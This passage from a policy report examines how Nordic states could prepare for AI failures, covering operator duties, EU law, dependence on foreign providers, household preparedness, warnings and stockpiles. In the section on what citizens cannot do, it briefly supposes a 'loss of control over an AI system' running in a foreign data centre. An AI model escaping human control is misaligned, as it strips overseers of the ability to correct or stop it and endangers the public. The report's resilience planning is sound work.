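| Operators of vital functions | Record AI dependencies and prove that the function can run without them | A timed test |
| Cloud and model providers | Report incidents, give notice of withdrawal and set priorities when capacity is short | Contracts and incident logs |
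| Other firms | Keep a basic continuity plan | No routine check |

#### Operators of vital functions

For each AI-dependent service, the operator would record the provider, the underlying model, the fallback and the date the fallback was last tested. It would also record how soon after a failure serious harm would begin and how soon the fallback would work, so that anyone reading the entry could see the gap.

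The operator would then have to prove that the times are right. A hospital pharmacy could disconnect its ordering system for one shift, reconnecting it if patients were at risk, and time how long staff took to place urgent orders by telephone. Because a one-shift test can't prove that the pharmacy would manage for fourteen days, the operator would also have to show who would work the remaining shifts and how large the backlog would become.

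A disconnection test does not cover errors at scale. To test for those, the supervisor could put a few deliberate mistakes into a copy of the system's output and measure how long staff took to notice. If serious harm would begin within two days and staff needed four days to notice, the operator would fail even with an excellent manual routine.

#### Cloud and model providers

A provider would report a serious incident to one named authority and to the customers affected. The report would have to state when the problem began and which results might be wrong, even if the cause was still unknown. A benefits office, for example, would need those details to know which decisions to reopen.

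Giving notice of a planned withdrawal is simple. A provider could give customers twelve months' notice before retiring a model that vital functions use, and let them export their data. But a provider that discovers a dangerous flaw should stop the model at once, and a government order may leave no time for advance notice. In those cases, the rules should require the provider to inform customers immediately, but not penalize it for the lack of advance notice. Otherwise a company might keep a dangerous model running to avoid a fine.

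Setting priorities takes less computing power from other customers than one might expect, as long as the priority group is small. Suppose a provider can supply only 40 units of computing power when its customers normally use 100, 15 of them for vital functions.

- If everyone gets an equal share, hospitals and advertisers both receive 40 percent of what they normally use.
- If vital functions come first, they receive all 15 units, and everyone else shares 25 units, or 29 percent of normal use.

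Suppose customers using 60 units have persuaded someone to classify them as vital. Even with priority, they would receive only two-thirds of what they need, and the hospital would lose service because too many others shared its priority. The authority responsible for each function should therefore approve the list of vital customers, not the provider or the customers themselves. The list would be sensitive because it would show a foreign company the country's weak points. Rival providers would also need legal advice before agreeing on whom to cut off. The Finnish agency's recent review of its network also considered competition law for the pools.

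#### Other firms

A one-page plan would be enough for a bakery that uses AI to write advertisements, and the bakery doesn't need an inspector. The plan would name the tasks that would stop if the AI failed, the person who decides when to work by hand, and the customer list to keep outside the system.

Checking every such plan would be poor value. To use invented figures, if 200,000 small firms each spent two days a year on compulsory paperwork at €400 a day, the cost would be €160 million. If 1,500 critical companies each spent fifty days on their AI dependencies at the same rate, it would be €30 million. The larger sum would buy much less protection, because most of the small firms support no vital function.

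Some small firms do, however. Before the attack on Miljödata in 2025, few people would have guessed that around 200 Swedish municipalities relied on its software. Operators' registers could reveal such a supplier before it fails. If the same company appeared in many municipalities' registers, the authority could move it into a stricter group.

### What EU law already requires

Much of this would add to duties that companies already have. Four EU laws come closest.

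| EU law | Who has duties | Closest duty | Missing for AI failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CER, on critical entities | Operators that governments identify as critical | Assess risks and dependencies, keep services going, report disruptions | An explicit test without AI |
| NIS2, on cybersecurity | Mainly medium-sized and large firms in listed sectors, including cloud services | Keep backups, manage supplier risks, send a first warning within 24 hours | A category for AI model providers |
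| DORA, on digital resilience in finance | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Keep a register of technology contracts and test exit plans | Everyone outside finance |
| AI Act | Companies that provide or use AI | Manage risks and report serious incidents | A duty to give customers notice of withdrawal |

DORA is the best model for operators' duties. It already requires a bank to record its technology suppliers and to have a tested plan for leaving those that provide its most important services. A hospital that orders medicine through an AI system has no equally specific duty, although a long failure there could harm patients more than one at a bank would harm customers.

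Reporting rules are stronger. The Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Critical Infrastructure Protection and Crisis Resilience Act* explains that Finnish operators must report anomalies that may disrupt essential services, so the duty can apply before any disruption occurs. But a company also needs to know whom to tell. The commerce committee complained that Finland's bill on critical entities split the tasks of a single contact point among several bodies and left some unassigned. A faulty AI model that affected power, water and banking could quickly expose that weakness.

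The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start applying in August 2026. An amendment in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as deciding benefit claims, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, the National Law Review reported that month. A municipality buying a system to assess benefit claims must therefore wait sixteen months longer for the full set of legal safeguards. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents.

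Even without the delay, the AI Act would miss some important dependencies. It classifies a system mainly by its purpose and the danger it poses to people's safety or rights. A drug wholesaler's stock-forecasting system would probably not count as high-risk, though a region's hospitals might run short of medicine without it. Planners should therefore write the dependency duties into the rules on critical entities and cybersecurity, which the delay does not affect.

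### When the provider is abroad

A Finnish authority can fine a Finnish water company, but it can't make an American AI company disobey the US government. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk shows how a customer can lose a supplier through a political decision, even when the technology works.

The dispute began when Anthropic asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions. A federal appeals court upheld the designation on 25 September 2026, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that a divided panel accepted national security as grounds for excluding Claude from the Pentagon's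 supply chain.

The designation told the government's own defence department and contractors to avoid the supplier, whereas the June suspension had told the supplier to cut off customers. A Norwegian engineering company that used Claude on work for the Pentagon might have to remove it, while a Norwegian hospital using Claude would be unaffected.

The court's reasoning matters more to Nordic planners than the ruling's direct effect. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Every company that runs a model on its own servers can change or withdraw it, so a Nordic government could make the same argument about any foreign AI service. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, warns that the ruling leaves contractors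 unsure what now counts as a risk. The uncertainty is real, although the association represents companies that would prefer a narrower definition.

The legal position may also change again. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of their ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. A customer caught in such a dispute can't plan around a repair time. It may have to replace its supplier within weeks and then learn a year later that it could have kept the old one.

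European law offers some leverage. DORA bars financial firms from using a foreign technology provider that regulators have designated as critical unless it sets up an EU subsidiary within a year of designation. The AI Act requires most foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU. A local office gives the authorities someone to contact and, if necessary, fine. Inviting its managers into a Finnish pool would probably also bring earlier warnings. But the parent company would still have to obey an American order, and a fine would not restore service.

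Only the duties on the domestic operator are therefore dependable. The operator can insist on notice and data export in its contract, and use different providers for its normal service and its fallback. A second American provider would help if the US government targeted a single company, as it did with Anthropic, but not if an order covered the whole industry. A hospital that can manage by hand for two weeks is protected for that long in either case.

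### Finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them

A duty to report a problem does little good if nobody has time to fix it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, uses the company's strongest models to find flaws in important software. Anthropic reports some of these flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who are often volunteers, and keeps a public ledger of the results.

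VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined the ledger as of 2 November. After duplicates and withdrawn reports were removed, 5,276 entries remained (Poireault, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026). Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed and reported another 4,866 to maintainers, while 193 were awaiting disclosure. Only 15 fixes had appeared in the ledger since early September. At that rate, fixing the 4,866 reported flaws would take about 49 years.

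The real situation is better than that. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 flaws for which maintainers have published a fix, whether or not they replied to the company's report, or about 12 percent of the 5,087 it had reported. Partners such as Microsoft and Cisco also make repairs to their own software that are not counted. Many reports were only a few weeks old. VulnCheck's harsh tone may be explained by the fact that it sells vulnerability data. Even so, most of the reported flaws seem to be unrepaired.

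Human review is the bottleneck both for the company that finds flaws and for the maintainers who receive its reports. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports over 29,000 possible flaws, of which the company's staff had been able to review only about 6,000. The company also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 of the reports he received and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities.

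AI may eventually take over more of the repairs, but the evidence so far is mixed. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious flaws under various conditions. The models rarely closed every known route of attack without changing how the software behaved. Newer models have since replaced both, so the success rate may already be out of date, but someone will probably still need to check the patches.

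New EU rules on digital products could add to the backlog before they reduce it. According to Dittmar & Indrenius' *National legislation complementing CRA regulation adopted*, the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, but manufacturers' core duties start only on 11 December 2027. In the meantime, a Nordic government could pay for repairs to the open-source software that its vital functions use. The operators' registers would show which programs those are. A few repairs to the software that runs water pumps, for example, would protect the public better than a large number of additional reports.

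### Choosing between law and goodwill

The Finnish pools work partly because companies can speak openly in them. An electricity company may describe an embarrassing failure to its competitors if they will do the same, but perhaps not to an inspector who can fine it. The commerce committee worried that the new rules on information could weaken companies' motivation to take part.

Relying on firms to prepare voluntarily for AI failures has two problems. A company pays for its own fallback, but most of the benefit goes to patients and customers, so even a public-spirited manager may put it off. A map of dependencies is also of limited use if the one wholesaler that everybody relies on declines to answer. Legal duties address both problems better, but they are slow to take effect, as the postponement of the AI Act's duties shows, and companies can satisfy them with paperwork.

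It is probably best to make a few simple, checkable tasks compulsory and leave the rest to the pools. Operators of vital functions should have to record their dependencies, report incidents and time their fallbacks. Pools are better suited to discussing near misses, comparing manual routines and working out how to share scarce experts. A pool could also write the detailed test for its industry, subject to the competent authority's approval, because a port and a pharmacy need different tests.

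Fines should be heavier for refusing to take a test or falsifying the result than for failing. If failing a test cost an operator €100,000 and skipping it cost only €20,000, a manager who expected to fail would skip it. A failed test should lead first to a deadline for closing the gap, with help from the pool.

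## Giving tasks to households and citizens

An authority can make a hospital prove that it can work without AI, but nobody inspects household supplies. For households, the Nordic states rely on a few legal duties, a lot of advice and voluntary work. Most people know the advice, but far fewer follow it, and it would need some changes to suit AI failures.

### What Sweden and Finland ask of people

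Sweden makes the broadest legal demand. Its total defence duty, the duty to help defend the country, applies from the year a person turns 16 to the end of the year they turn 70. MCF's *Total defence* mentions only Swedish citizens, but *In from the Cold* (Adamson and Moyer, 2024) says the duty covers all residents. In January 2024 the government also partly revived civil conscription, which it had abolished in 2008. It planned to start with about 300 people who had worked in the emergency services and then move on to the energy sector. MCF now reports that civil conscripts are in training.

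Authorities ask less of households but reach more people. MCF's *Budskapsplattform Beredskapsveckan 2026* (2026) recommends that people be able to manage for at least a week without help. Norway also advises a week, and Denmark three days. Finland advises 72 hours, the minimum the EU adopted in its March 2025 preparedness strategy. None of these periods would cover a fourteen-day failure, but they give the authorities time to organise help.

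Finland bases its military defence on conscription, and the Finnish Government also calls individuals "key security actors". Individuals have a constitutional right to security and a responsibility to contribute to it as far as they can. That responsibility means looking after their physical and mental health, using digital services safely, helping neighbours and doing their jobs in a crisis. For example, a payroll clerk who can still calculate wages by hand may contribute most by going to work.

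Voluntary organisations train people and provide expertise. During a disruption, established Finnish organisations also coordinate people who want to help but belong to no organisation. In Sweden, membership of voluntary defence organisations reached a record in 2022, according to Adamson and Moyer.

### How many households follow the advice

Households in Sweden are less likely to have a week's supply of water than of food. In a December 2025 survey of 8,108 people, Origo Group's *Hemberedskap 2025* (2025) found that 61 percent had food for at least a week but only 36 percent had enough to drink. *Klarar du dig sju dagar hemma?* (Habbe, 2026) reports that the polling company Verian asked about food and water together and found that 67 percent would run out within a week. The grocery chain ICA, which gains if people stock up, commissioned Verian's poll, but the two results are consistent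 because a household can last only as long as its scarcer supply.

People may also overestimate their supplies. The Norwegian research institute Nofima surveyed 825 people in the Follo region, and half said they had enough food at home. The researchers suspected that many were too optimistic after seeing their lists of what was in their cupboards, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Studie*. Households with two adults and children had nine litres of water on average, but the official advice is 20 litres per person, or at least 60 for these households.

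Lack of awareness is not the main reason households are unprepared. In June 2025, 95 percent of Danes had some knowledge of the official advice, but only 40 percent of households had the recommended supplies, according to *Under halvdelen af danskerne har taget "prepping" til sig* by the grocers' association DSK. In the Swedish survey for ICA, 55 percent had thought about improving their supplies in the past year but had not done so. The most common explanation they gave was that they kept putting it off.

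About half of Finnish households are very or fairly well prepared, according to a survey of 1,011 adults in the National Emergency Supply Agency's *Finns rely on guidelines, information and support from loved ones* (2026). Two in three respondents knew what to do in a power cut, but fewer than half knew what to do if information networks failed. The second result is more worrying for an AI failure, which could disrupt digital services without cutting power.

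### Whether brochures change behaviour

In 2018, Sweden sent the brochure *If Crisis or War Comes* to 4.8 million households. *Staten som kommunikatör* (Brommesson and Bengtsson, 2019) reports a panel survey conducted immediately before the campaign and two weeks after it. Afterwards, respondents assigned more responsibility for civil preparedness to various parties, including citizens, but their trust in the authorities had not changed significantly. The before-and-after design is a strength, but the study measured attitudes, and two weeks is a short time to change habits.

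In a follow-up survey a year later, 63 percent of respondents said the brochure had made them think more about how they would cope, according to MSB (2019), as MCF was then called. Eriksson and Denk (2024), in *Medborgarengagemang i hemberedskap i kampanj- och kristider*, cite a figure of only 22 percent for those who had done something to prepare since receiving it. In their own 2023 survey of about 1,700 people, 39 percent had deliberately bought supplies since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The war may explain much of that increase.

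Sweden sent out a new edition of its preparedness brochure in late 2024. MSB's *Undersökning visar* (2025) compares web-panel surveys from before and after the mailing; the later one had 2,009 respondents. The share planning to improve their preparedness rose from 57 to 63 percent, and the share who knew where to find information rose from 58 to 68 percent. But every household was due to receive the brochure, so there was no group without it for comparison, and people who planned to prepare may not have done so.

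Norway's results are also mixed. In a survey of 1,016 adults, DSB's *Befolkningsundersøkelse om norske husholdningers bevissthet og atferd knyttet til egenberedskap* (2026) found that 59 percent of those who had read the Norwegian brochure said it had led them to act. The share of households storing water rose from 47 to 54 percent between 2024 and 2025. The share who felt fairly or well prepared for a week rose only from 44 to 47 percent, an increase that could be due to chance.

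Events can also prompt people to prepare. After unknown drones flew over Danish airports in autumn 2025, more than four in ten Danes said the drones had led them to prepare more or consider doing so, according to *Droner får flere danskere til at preppe*.

A government could get better evidence quite cheaply by sending the next brochure to a randomly chosen half of municipalities a month early, then asking households in both halves how many litres of water they have stored. News coverage would reach both groups and make the difference harder to detect, but the result would still be more informative than asking readers whether a brochure had influenced them.

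### Household tasks in an AI failure

During a fourteen-day AI outage, a household might keep its water and power but have a bank card rejected, a benefit payment arrive late or a carer fail to come. A week's food and water would still help, partly by keeping people out of queues, but other preparations would matter more than they do in a storm. The figures in this table come from DSB's Norwegian survey, and the uses listed for an AI outage are inferences.

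| Household task | When it would help | Norwegian households or adults |
|---|---|---|
| Keep some cash | Fraud screening rejects valid cards | 42 percent have cash at home |
| Own a battery-powered radio | Phones or websites stop working | 44 percent have a digital one |
| Know where to find official information | False messages are circulating | 33 percent know where to find their municipality's |
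| Keep a paper list of medicines | A pharmacy or clinic loses its records | Not measured |
| Keep copies of benefit decisions and payslips | A benefits system rejects valid claims | Not measured |

MCF's *Sju dagar* (2026) recommends that each adult who can afford it keep SEK 1,000 in cash to cover a week's essential purchases. It also advises people to have accounts at different banks, cards from different networks and a mobile payment service. These precautions could fail together if the banks used the same AI model to screen for fraud, and customers could not know that in advance. Cash avoids the problem as long as shops accept it and can give change.

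The copies of decisions and payslips are for cases where an AI system wrongly rejects many claims. An officer reopening a case by hand will need to know what the claimant earned and received before the error. Copies kept at home might save weeks of searching, although the benefits office should keep its own records too.

### Listing people with scarce skills

Under civil conscription, Sweden finds people with relevant experience, trains them and gives them a post. The same approach could work for AI failures. In the fourteen-day case, four extra people deciding applications by hand nearly halved the backlog. If a municipality can reach only half the people on its list on a given morning, and only half of those are free, it needs 16 names to get four people. It could start with retired benefits officers, then add former pump operators, pharmacists and switchboard staff.

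Besides recording each volunteer's name and telephone number, the municipality has to agree on pay and confidentiality beforehand and make sure that the volunteer can open the paper files. It also has to check for double counting, because a retired nurse may already be on a hospital's list. Skills fade, so everyone on the list should work a practice shift each year. Total defence duty is designed for war, so a list for peacetime failures would probably have to rely on voluntary contracts.

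People without special skills can help too. Red Cross volunteers could phone home-care clients or knock on their doors to ask whether a carer had come. They should report a missed insulin injection immediately, but not give the injection themselves.

### Psychological defence when false messages are cheap

Sweden has a separate agency for psychological defence, which means protecting society from hostile foreign powers that manipulate people with false or misleading information. The Psychological Defence Agency's *The role of psychological defence in total defence* describes how it trains public bodies, voluntary groups and the population to recognise such attempts. The agency expects public bodies to counter them quickly, publish accurate information and cooperate with others.

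This would help if a foreign state used an AI outage to spread rumours that pensions had been cancelled. But the agency's description of its task doesn't cover a Swedish fraudster who clones a mayor's voice, or a faulty chatbot that gives thousands of people the wrong emergency number. People receiving these messages couldn't tell who was behind them, so the government should decide in advance who responds when the source is unknown. The authority whose name or service is involved would be a sensible choice, with the agency advising it.

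Teaching people to spot fakes becomes less effective as fakes become cheaper to produce, because senders can send each person more of them. Suppose residents correctly reject 90 percent of false messages. If each person receives one, 10 percent are fooled. If each receives five, and the mistakes are independent, about 41 percent (1 − 0.9⁵) are fooled at least once.

A simple rule would protect them better because they could follow it without judging whether a voice or picture is real. The 2018 Swedish brochure gave such a rule for wartime, which Adamson and Moyer quote: "All information to the effect that resistance is to cease is false." An authority could promise never to ask for a login code or a bank transfer by telephone or text message. It would have to keep that promise without exception, since people would learn to ignore the rule after one genuine message asking for a code.

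### A public warning that people can check

Sweden's warning channels include outdoor sirens, mobile phone alerts, the radio channel P4 and the website Krisinformation.se. The following procedure is a proposal for using such channels in an AI failure. Suppose some home-care clients have had no visits on the second day of the fourteen-day case.

1. **Confirm the facts.** The duty officer speaks directly to the home-care managers and does not rely on an AI summary of their reports.
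2. **Write the message.** It tells clients to ring a given number or send someone to the library if no carer has come by 2 p.m. It also gives the time of the next message, 4 p.m.
3. **Get a second approval.** Another official checks the telephone number, the area and the instructions.
4. **Prove who is calling.** The officer contacts the broadcaster, which hangs up and rings back on a number from a printed list. The officer then gives a code word agreed in advance. A cloned voice alone would not pass these checks.
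5. **Use independent channels.** The broadcaster reads the message on the radio, and the municipality publishes it online, sends it to phones and puts up paper notices. At least one channel must work without the failed AI provider.
6. **Let residents check it.** Someone who receives the text message ignores any link in it and turns on P4 or types in the address of an official website.
7. **Keep the next appointment.** The municipality issues an update at 4 p.m. even if nothing has changed, because silence would give false messages more room.

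The sixth step builds on an existing practice. According to MCF, the responsible authority or company has confirmed the information on Krisinformation.se and also publishes it on its own website, so a resident can compare the two. Matching messages are good evidence of who issued them, but they don't prove that the information is correct. The websites would also be less reliable than a familiar radio channel if an adversary could forge traffic protected by older cryptography.

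The procedure works only if people know where to check. In the Swedish municipality of Höör, two in three residents knew that P4 was the emergency radio channel, according to Höörs kommun's *Medborgarnas hemberedskap 2024* (2024). In Norway, the share of people who knew where to find their municipality's crisis information fell from 41 to 33 percent in a year. Printing the radio channel and web address on something people keep, such as a fridge magnet, might help.

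### What citizens cannot usefully do

Households cannot stop a loss of control over an AI system. Switching off a home computer has almost no effect on a model running in a foreign data centre, and asking people to do it could distract them from useful tasks. People can update their devices to help protect themselves from criminals, but this doesn't protect infrastructure such as power stations.

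A claimant also cannot tell whether a rejected application is an isolated mistake or one of thousands. The claimant can appeal, but somebody in the benefits office has to count the appeals and look for a pattern. Each appeal would be much more useful if a rule required a manual check whenever appeals doubled in one week.

Advice for the first day of a failure should include what not to do, because some well-meant actions do harm. If people start stocking up only after the failure begins, they empty the shelves for those who could not afford to buy earlier. If they ring the emergency number to ask what is happening, someone with a heart attack may have to wait.

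### How much inconvenience people might accept

DNV Cyber, which sells cybersecurity services, reports in *Cyber threats harden Finnish attitudes* that 61 percent of Finns surveyed said they would accept measures such as government access to personal data or limits on mobile connectivity if these helped prevent or stop cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Finns appeared more willing than people in the other Nordic countries.

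The Finnish sample had 500 members of the public. The research company FT Longitude surveyed them online in November and December 2025, using market research panels with quotas for age and gender, according to DNV Cyber's *We must all take more responsibility to protect Sweden's critical infrastructure*. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, but this sample wasn't random, so the real uncertainty could be larger.

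The wording is a bigger problem than the sample. Someone might accept a day without mobile data but object strongly to the government reading their messages, and the reported result combines the two. The question also assumes that the measures would help, which people often disagree about in a real emergency. It doesn't cover losing an AI service for two months. A minister could reasonably take the result as a sign that a short, well-explained restriction might be acceptable, but not as consent to a long shutdown. Limiting mobile connectivity would also block one of the main ways to warn people.

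### People who cannot follow the advice

Advice to buy supplies is of little use to a family that struggles to buy food for the current month. Røde Kors' *Klar til kriser?* (2026) surveyed 2,137 parents in Denmark who had received Christmas aid. Half lacked a three-day supply of food and drink, compared with 24 percent of the general population in a separate survey. One parent described emptying the cupboards and freezer to feed herself and her son. The gap is large, though the exact share is uncertain because only 34 percent of those invited completed the questionnaire.

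The Danish parents were also more likely to doubt that the authorities could handle a crisis effectively (32 percent, compared with 17 percent of the population). In Sweden, Eriksson and Denk found that people with higher incomes and more education engaged more with home preparedness. A campaign that relies on brochures may therefore give the most help to people who need it least.

Language is another difficulty. Researchers from Umeå and Karlstad universities read the 2024 Swedish brochure with 21 non-native speakers (Gudmundsson 2026, *Erfarenheter kan påverka hur vi tolkar Sveriges krisråd*). The printed version delivered to homes was in Swedish, and several participants needed relatives, friends or digital translation tools to understand it. Some lived in temporary or shared housing with little room for supplies. The interviews can't show how common these problems are, but they show how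 an AI failure could make things worse, because translation tools might stop working just when a warning arrives.

In Sweden, Försvarsdepartementet's *Om krisen eller kriget kommer* (2024) lists versions in 11 other languages, easy Swedish, sign language, audio and Braille. Municipalities should translate the standard warnings for an AI failure in advance and keep printed copies. People without a smartphone also need a place to go, such as a library with a staffed desk. In Norway, only 14 percent of respondents knew whether their municipality had a fixed meeting place for major emergencies.

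Poor households given food parcels for a crisis would probably, and understandably, eat them beforehand. A local food reserve that opens during an emergency would be more dependable. Small cash grants could help families buy radios and water containers, which they are less likely to use up.

#### The complaint about shifting responsibility

A broader complaint is that governments are handing their own work to individuals. The Finnish Government itself expects technological and demographic trends to place "more and more responsibility on the individual". MCF replies that when people who can prepare do so, society can direct more resources to those who really need help.

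The reply holds for a storm, within limits. Suppose a town has 100,000 residents and can supply 20,000 of them for a week. If a third of residents have their own supplies, about 67,000 need help. If half do, 50,000 need help, still far more than the town can supply. Household preparedness reduces the shortage, but the town still needs stockpiles and staff. Most Swedes seem to accept that households and municipalities share responsibility. In Origo Group's survey, 76 percent said they had a large responsibility for supplying their household in a crisis, and 71 percent said their municipality had one.

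The complaint is stronger for AI failures, because households rarely choose to depend on the AI system. If a benefits office replaces staff with an AI system and then advises claimants to save for late payments, it keeps the savings and passes the risk to people with almost no money. The office should have to provide a fallback first. A simple one would be to repeat last month's payment to existing claimants when the system fails and correct any differences later. Staff would still need to decide new claims by hand.

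## Building stockpiles and ways to work without AI

Preparing for an AI failure means storing goods, as Finland has done for decades, and maintaining ways of working that hardly anyone uses on a normal day. A hospital that orders by telephone needs a wholesaler with medicine in stock, and a benefits office can decide claims by hand only if its officers still know how.

### How Finland stores goods

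The Finnish Government set the current targets for security of supply in October 2024 (Statsrådet, 2024). The decision does not have the force of law, but it guides ministries, municipalities and the National Emergency Supply Agency.

| Goods | How much | Who keeps them |
|---|---|---|
| Grain | At least six months of average human consumption | The state |
| Fuel | Enough for at least five months of crisis | The state and fuel importers |
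| Medicines | Depends on the product | Drug companies and importers |
| Seed and protein feed | No period given | The state |

Actual stocks can be larger. The Nordic Labour Journal's *Finnish preparedness* put the grain reserve at nine months.

Finland relies on keeping food factories and deliveries running rather than storing finished food for the whole population, which its government considers unrealistic because of the volume, storage conditions and shelf life. Six months of grain would not keep shops stocked in the first week of an AI failure if mills, bakeries and hauliers could no longer plan their work.

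According to the National Emergency Supply Agency's *Methods and tools*, Finland stockpiles in three ways:

- **State reserves** are the agency's own responsibility.
- **Compulsory stocks** are those that the law requires companies to hold. Fuel importers, for example, must store two months of their average net imports, according to the International Energy Agency's *Compulsory Stockholding of Imported Fuels*.
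- **Security stocks** come from agreements between the agency and individual companies.

Companies rotate even the state reserves through ordinary trade. They agree with the agency how much they must hold, and they sell old stock and replace it. For example, a merchant required to hold 10,000 tonnes of grain could buy 1,000 fresh tonnes each month and then sell the oldest 1,000. The reserve would never fall below 10,000 tonnes, and no grain in it would be more than about ten months old.

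Finland's medicines agency, Fimea, confirms the medicines that companies must store and checks that they store them, according to its *Obligatory storing of medicines*. The National Emergency Supply Agency compensates the companies for the cost. To make the system more flexible, the Finnish Government's bill, *Act amending the Act on Mandatory Reserve Supplies of Medicines*, would let Fimea approve smaller stocks in some situations.

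A reserve also needs someone with the authority to release it. Finland's government authorises the national stockpiling agency to release emergency oil stocks, according to the International Energy Agency's *Finland's legislation on oil security*. Companies may keep up to 30 percent of their compulsory oil stocks abroad. If Finland reserved computing capacity for AI failures, it would need similar rules on who can release it and how much can be kept abroad.

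#### Who pays

Finns pay for the stocks mainly through a small fee on electricity. In 2025 the fee raised €36.4 million, less than the €40.0 million that stockpiling cost. The National Emergency Supply Agency had been running persistent deficits. Excluding capital costs, stockpiling came to €4.53 per resident. A new law raised the fee, and the agency's *Funding* puts expected revenue at about €66 million in 2026 and €92 million in 2027.

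The money goes into a fund outside the state budget. It has a balance of about €2 billion, but most of that is the stocks themselves. The fund can borrow up to €600 million in a crisis with the government's permission.

The fund can also pay for technical backup arrangements and essential cybersecurity, so it could probably cover some fallbacks for AI failures. But Statsrådet does not normally want it to finance long-term work that belongs in a ministry's budget. So the fund might pay for reserve servers, but a hospital would have to pay for training its nurses itself.

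#### Sweden's new reserves

Sweden has to rebuild stocks it gave up after the Cold War. The government has allotted more than SEK 37.5 billion to civil defence by 2030 and is setting up new grain reserves, starting in the north. That total covers much more than stockpiles, so it is not comparable to the Finnish fund. Starting late at least lets Swedish authorities plan their reserves of goods and their fallbacks for AI together.

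### What an AI failure adds to the list

Stockpiles of food, fuel, medicines and spare parts are useful whatever the cause of a disruption. Diesel, for example, keeps a hospital's generators running whether a storm or a faulty AI system has cut the power. But staff have to be able to find the goods. If the only record of which warehouse holds the insulin is in an AI system, a printed inventory may help more than another month's supply.

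Statsrådet wants society to withstand digital disruptions by using alternative ways of working and backup systems and connections. The table applies this approach to AI.

| Fallback | What to keep ready | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Manual procedure | Printed instructions, forms and telephone numbers | Goes out of date when the rules change |
| Trained staff | People who have recently done the work by hand | Skills fade and people leave |
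| Offline data | A recent copy of client lists and stock levels | Can be useless within days |
| Simpler software | A program with fixed rules on separate computers | Handles only standard cases |
| Spare computing capacity | Reserved servers in another data centre | Doesn't help if the model is faulty |
| Locally held model | A copy on the organisation's own machines | May have the same flaw as the original |

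The right backup depends on the failure. Spare computing capacity helps when a data centre burns down. But if a benefits model rejects valid claims, it will make the same errors on other servers, so the benefits office needs staff or a simpler program to assess claims instead.

No foreign company can withdraw a locally held model, and the model doesn't change overnight through an update. Local models would therefore have been a good fallback when Anthropic's models were suspended in June 2026. They are a poor fallback in a forced shutdown if they have the same dangerous flaw as the model the government has banned. In a loss of control, the authorities might even want to switch off the servers reserved for local models. A municipality should therefore never have a local model as its only fallback.

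Offline data can be the cheapest item on the list. But a saved copy of the home-care visits would contain sensitive medical details, so the office would have to encrypt it and make sure the morning shift could open it.

### Why software and skills don't keep like grain

Software is harder to stockpile than grain, which deteriorates slowly and predictably and can be used with newer equipment. A stored program doesn't deteriorate, but the technology and rules around it change. After three years on a shelf, it may not run on the office's new computers or read its new files. It may also calculate benefits at an old rate, and attackers may have learned how to break into it.

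An office can't buy experience and store it like supplies, because skills fade when people don't use them and are lost when those people leave.

Finland's stock rotation suggests a way to keep manual routines usable. Companies there keep reserve grain fresh by passing it through their normal business, and an office could similarly do some of its normal work manually. If a few officers decide real cases by hand each day, somebody will soon notice that a form is out of date or that the old program no longer opens, which wouldn't happen if the instructions sat unused in a sealed envelope.

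### When the backup fails with the original

Suppose a hospital's main AI service and its backup are each down 1 percent of the time. If they fail independently, both are down 0.01 percent of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. But if half of each service's downtime comes from outages at a cloud provider they share, the backup gives far less protection, because both are down for at least 44 hours a year.

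Products from different suppliers can still fail together, because they may be built on the same model or use different models that run in the same data centre. In 2024 the National Emergency Supply Agency reported that cloud use was common among organisations critical to security of supply. A purchaser should therefore ask which model, cloud, network and login service each product needs, and treat anything two products share as something that can disable both.

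A single fault can stop payment cards of different brands. Danmarks Nationalbank's *Danes are paying more digitally* (2026) advises households to have at least two physical cards of different brands, which helps if one brand has a fault. But a second brand would probably not have helped on 4 September 2026, when a system change by the payment company Nets led to refused payments for about 20 minutes. Nets told the news agency Ritzau that all payments with Danish-issued cards seemed to have been affected, according to B.T.'s *Fejl hos Nets afviste kortbetalinger fredag eftermiddag* (2026).

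It was Nets' third known failure in little over a year. After large outages in July 2025 and May 2026, the Danish financial regulator had already found shortcomings in how Nets managed IT risks, emergency preparedness and its own suppliers, and had ordered improvements (B.T., *Finanstilsynet giver Nets flere påbud efter store IT-nedbrud*, 2026). Customers who rely on a supplier's promise of resilience may find out too late that the supplier can't keep it.

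The Bank of Finland Bulletin's *Role of cooperation highlighted amid escalating global tensions* calls for "mutually independent capabilities" in payments. It describes cash as the only fully autonomous way to pay at a checkout when digital systems fail. Offices can similarly fall back on paper.

### Offline payments as a working example

Nordic central banks and companies have recently built a fallback that millions of people can use. Normally, a shop's card terminal asks the customer's bank to approve each purchase. The Riksbank's *Offline payments* explains what happens in Sweden if the connection is down:

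1. The customer inserts a physical card and enters the PIN.
2. The chip on the card approves the purchase itself, up to a limit.
3. The terminal stores the payment.
4. When the connection returns, the terminal sends the payment on. The shop gets its money and the bank charges the customer's account.

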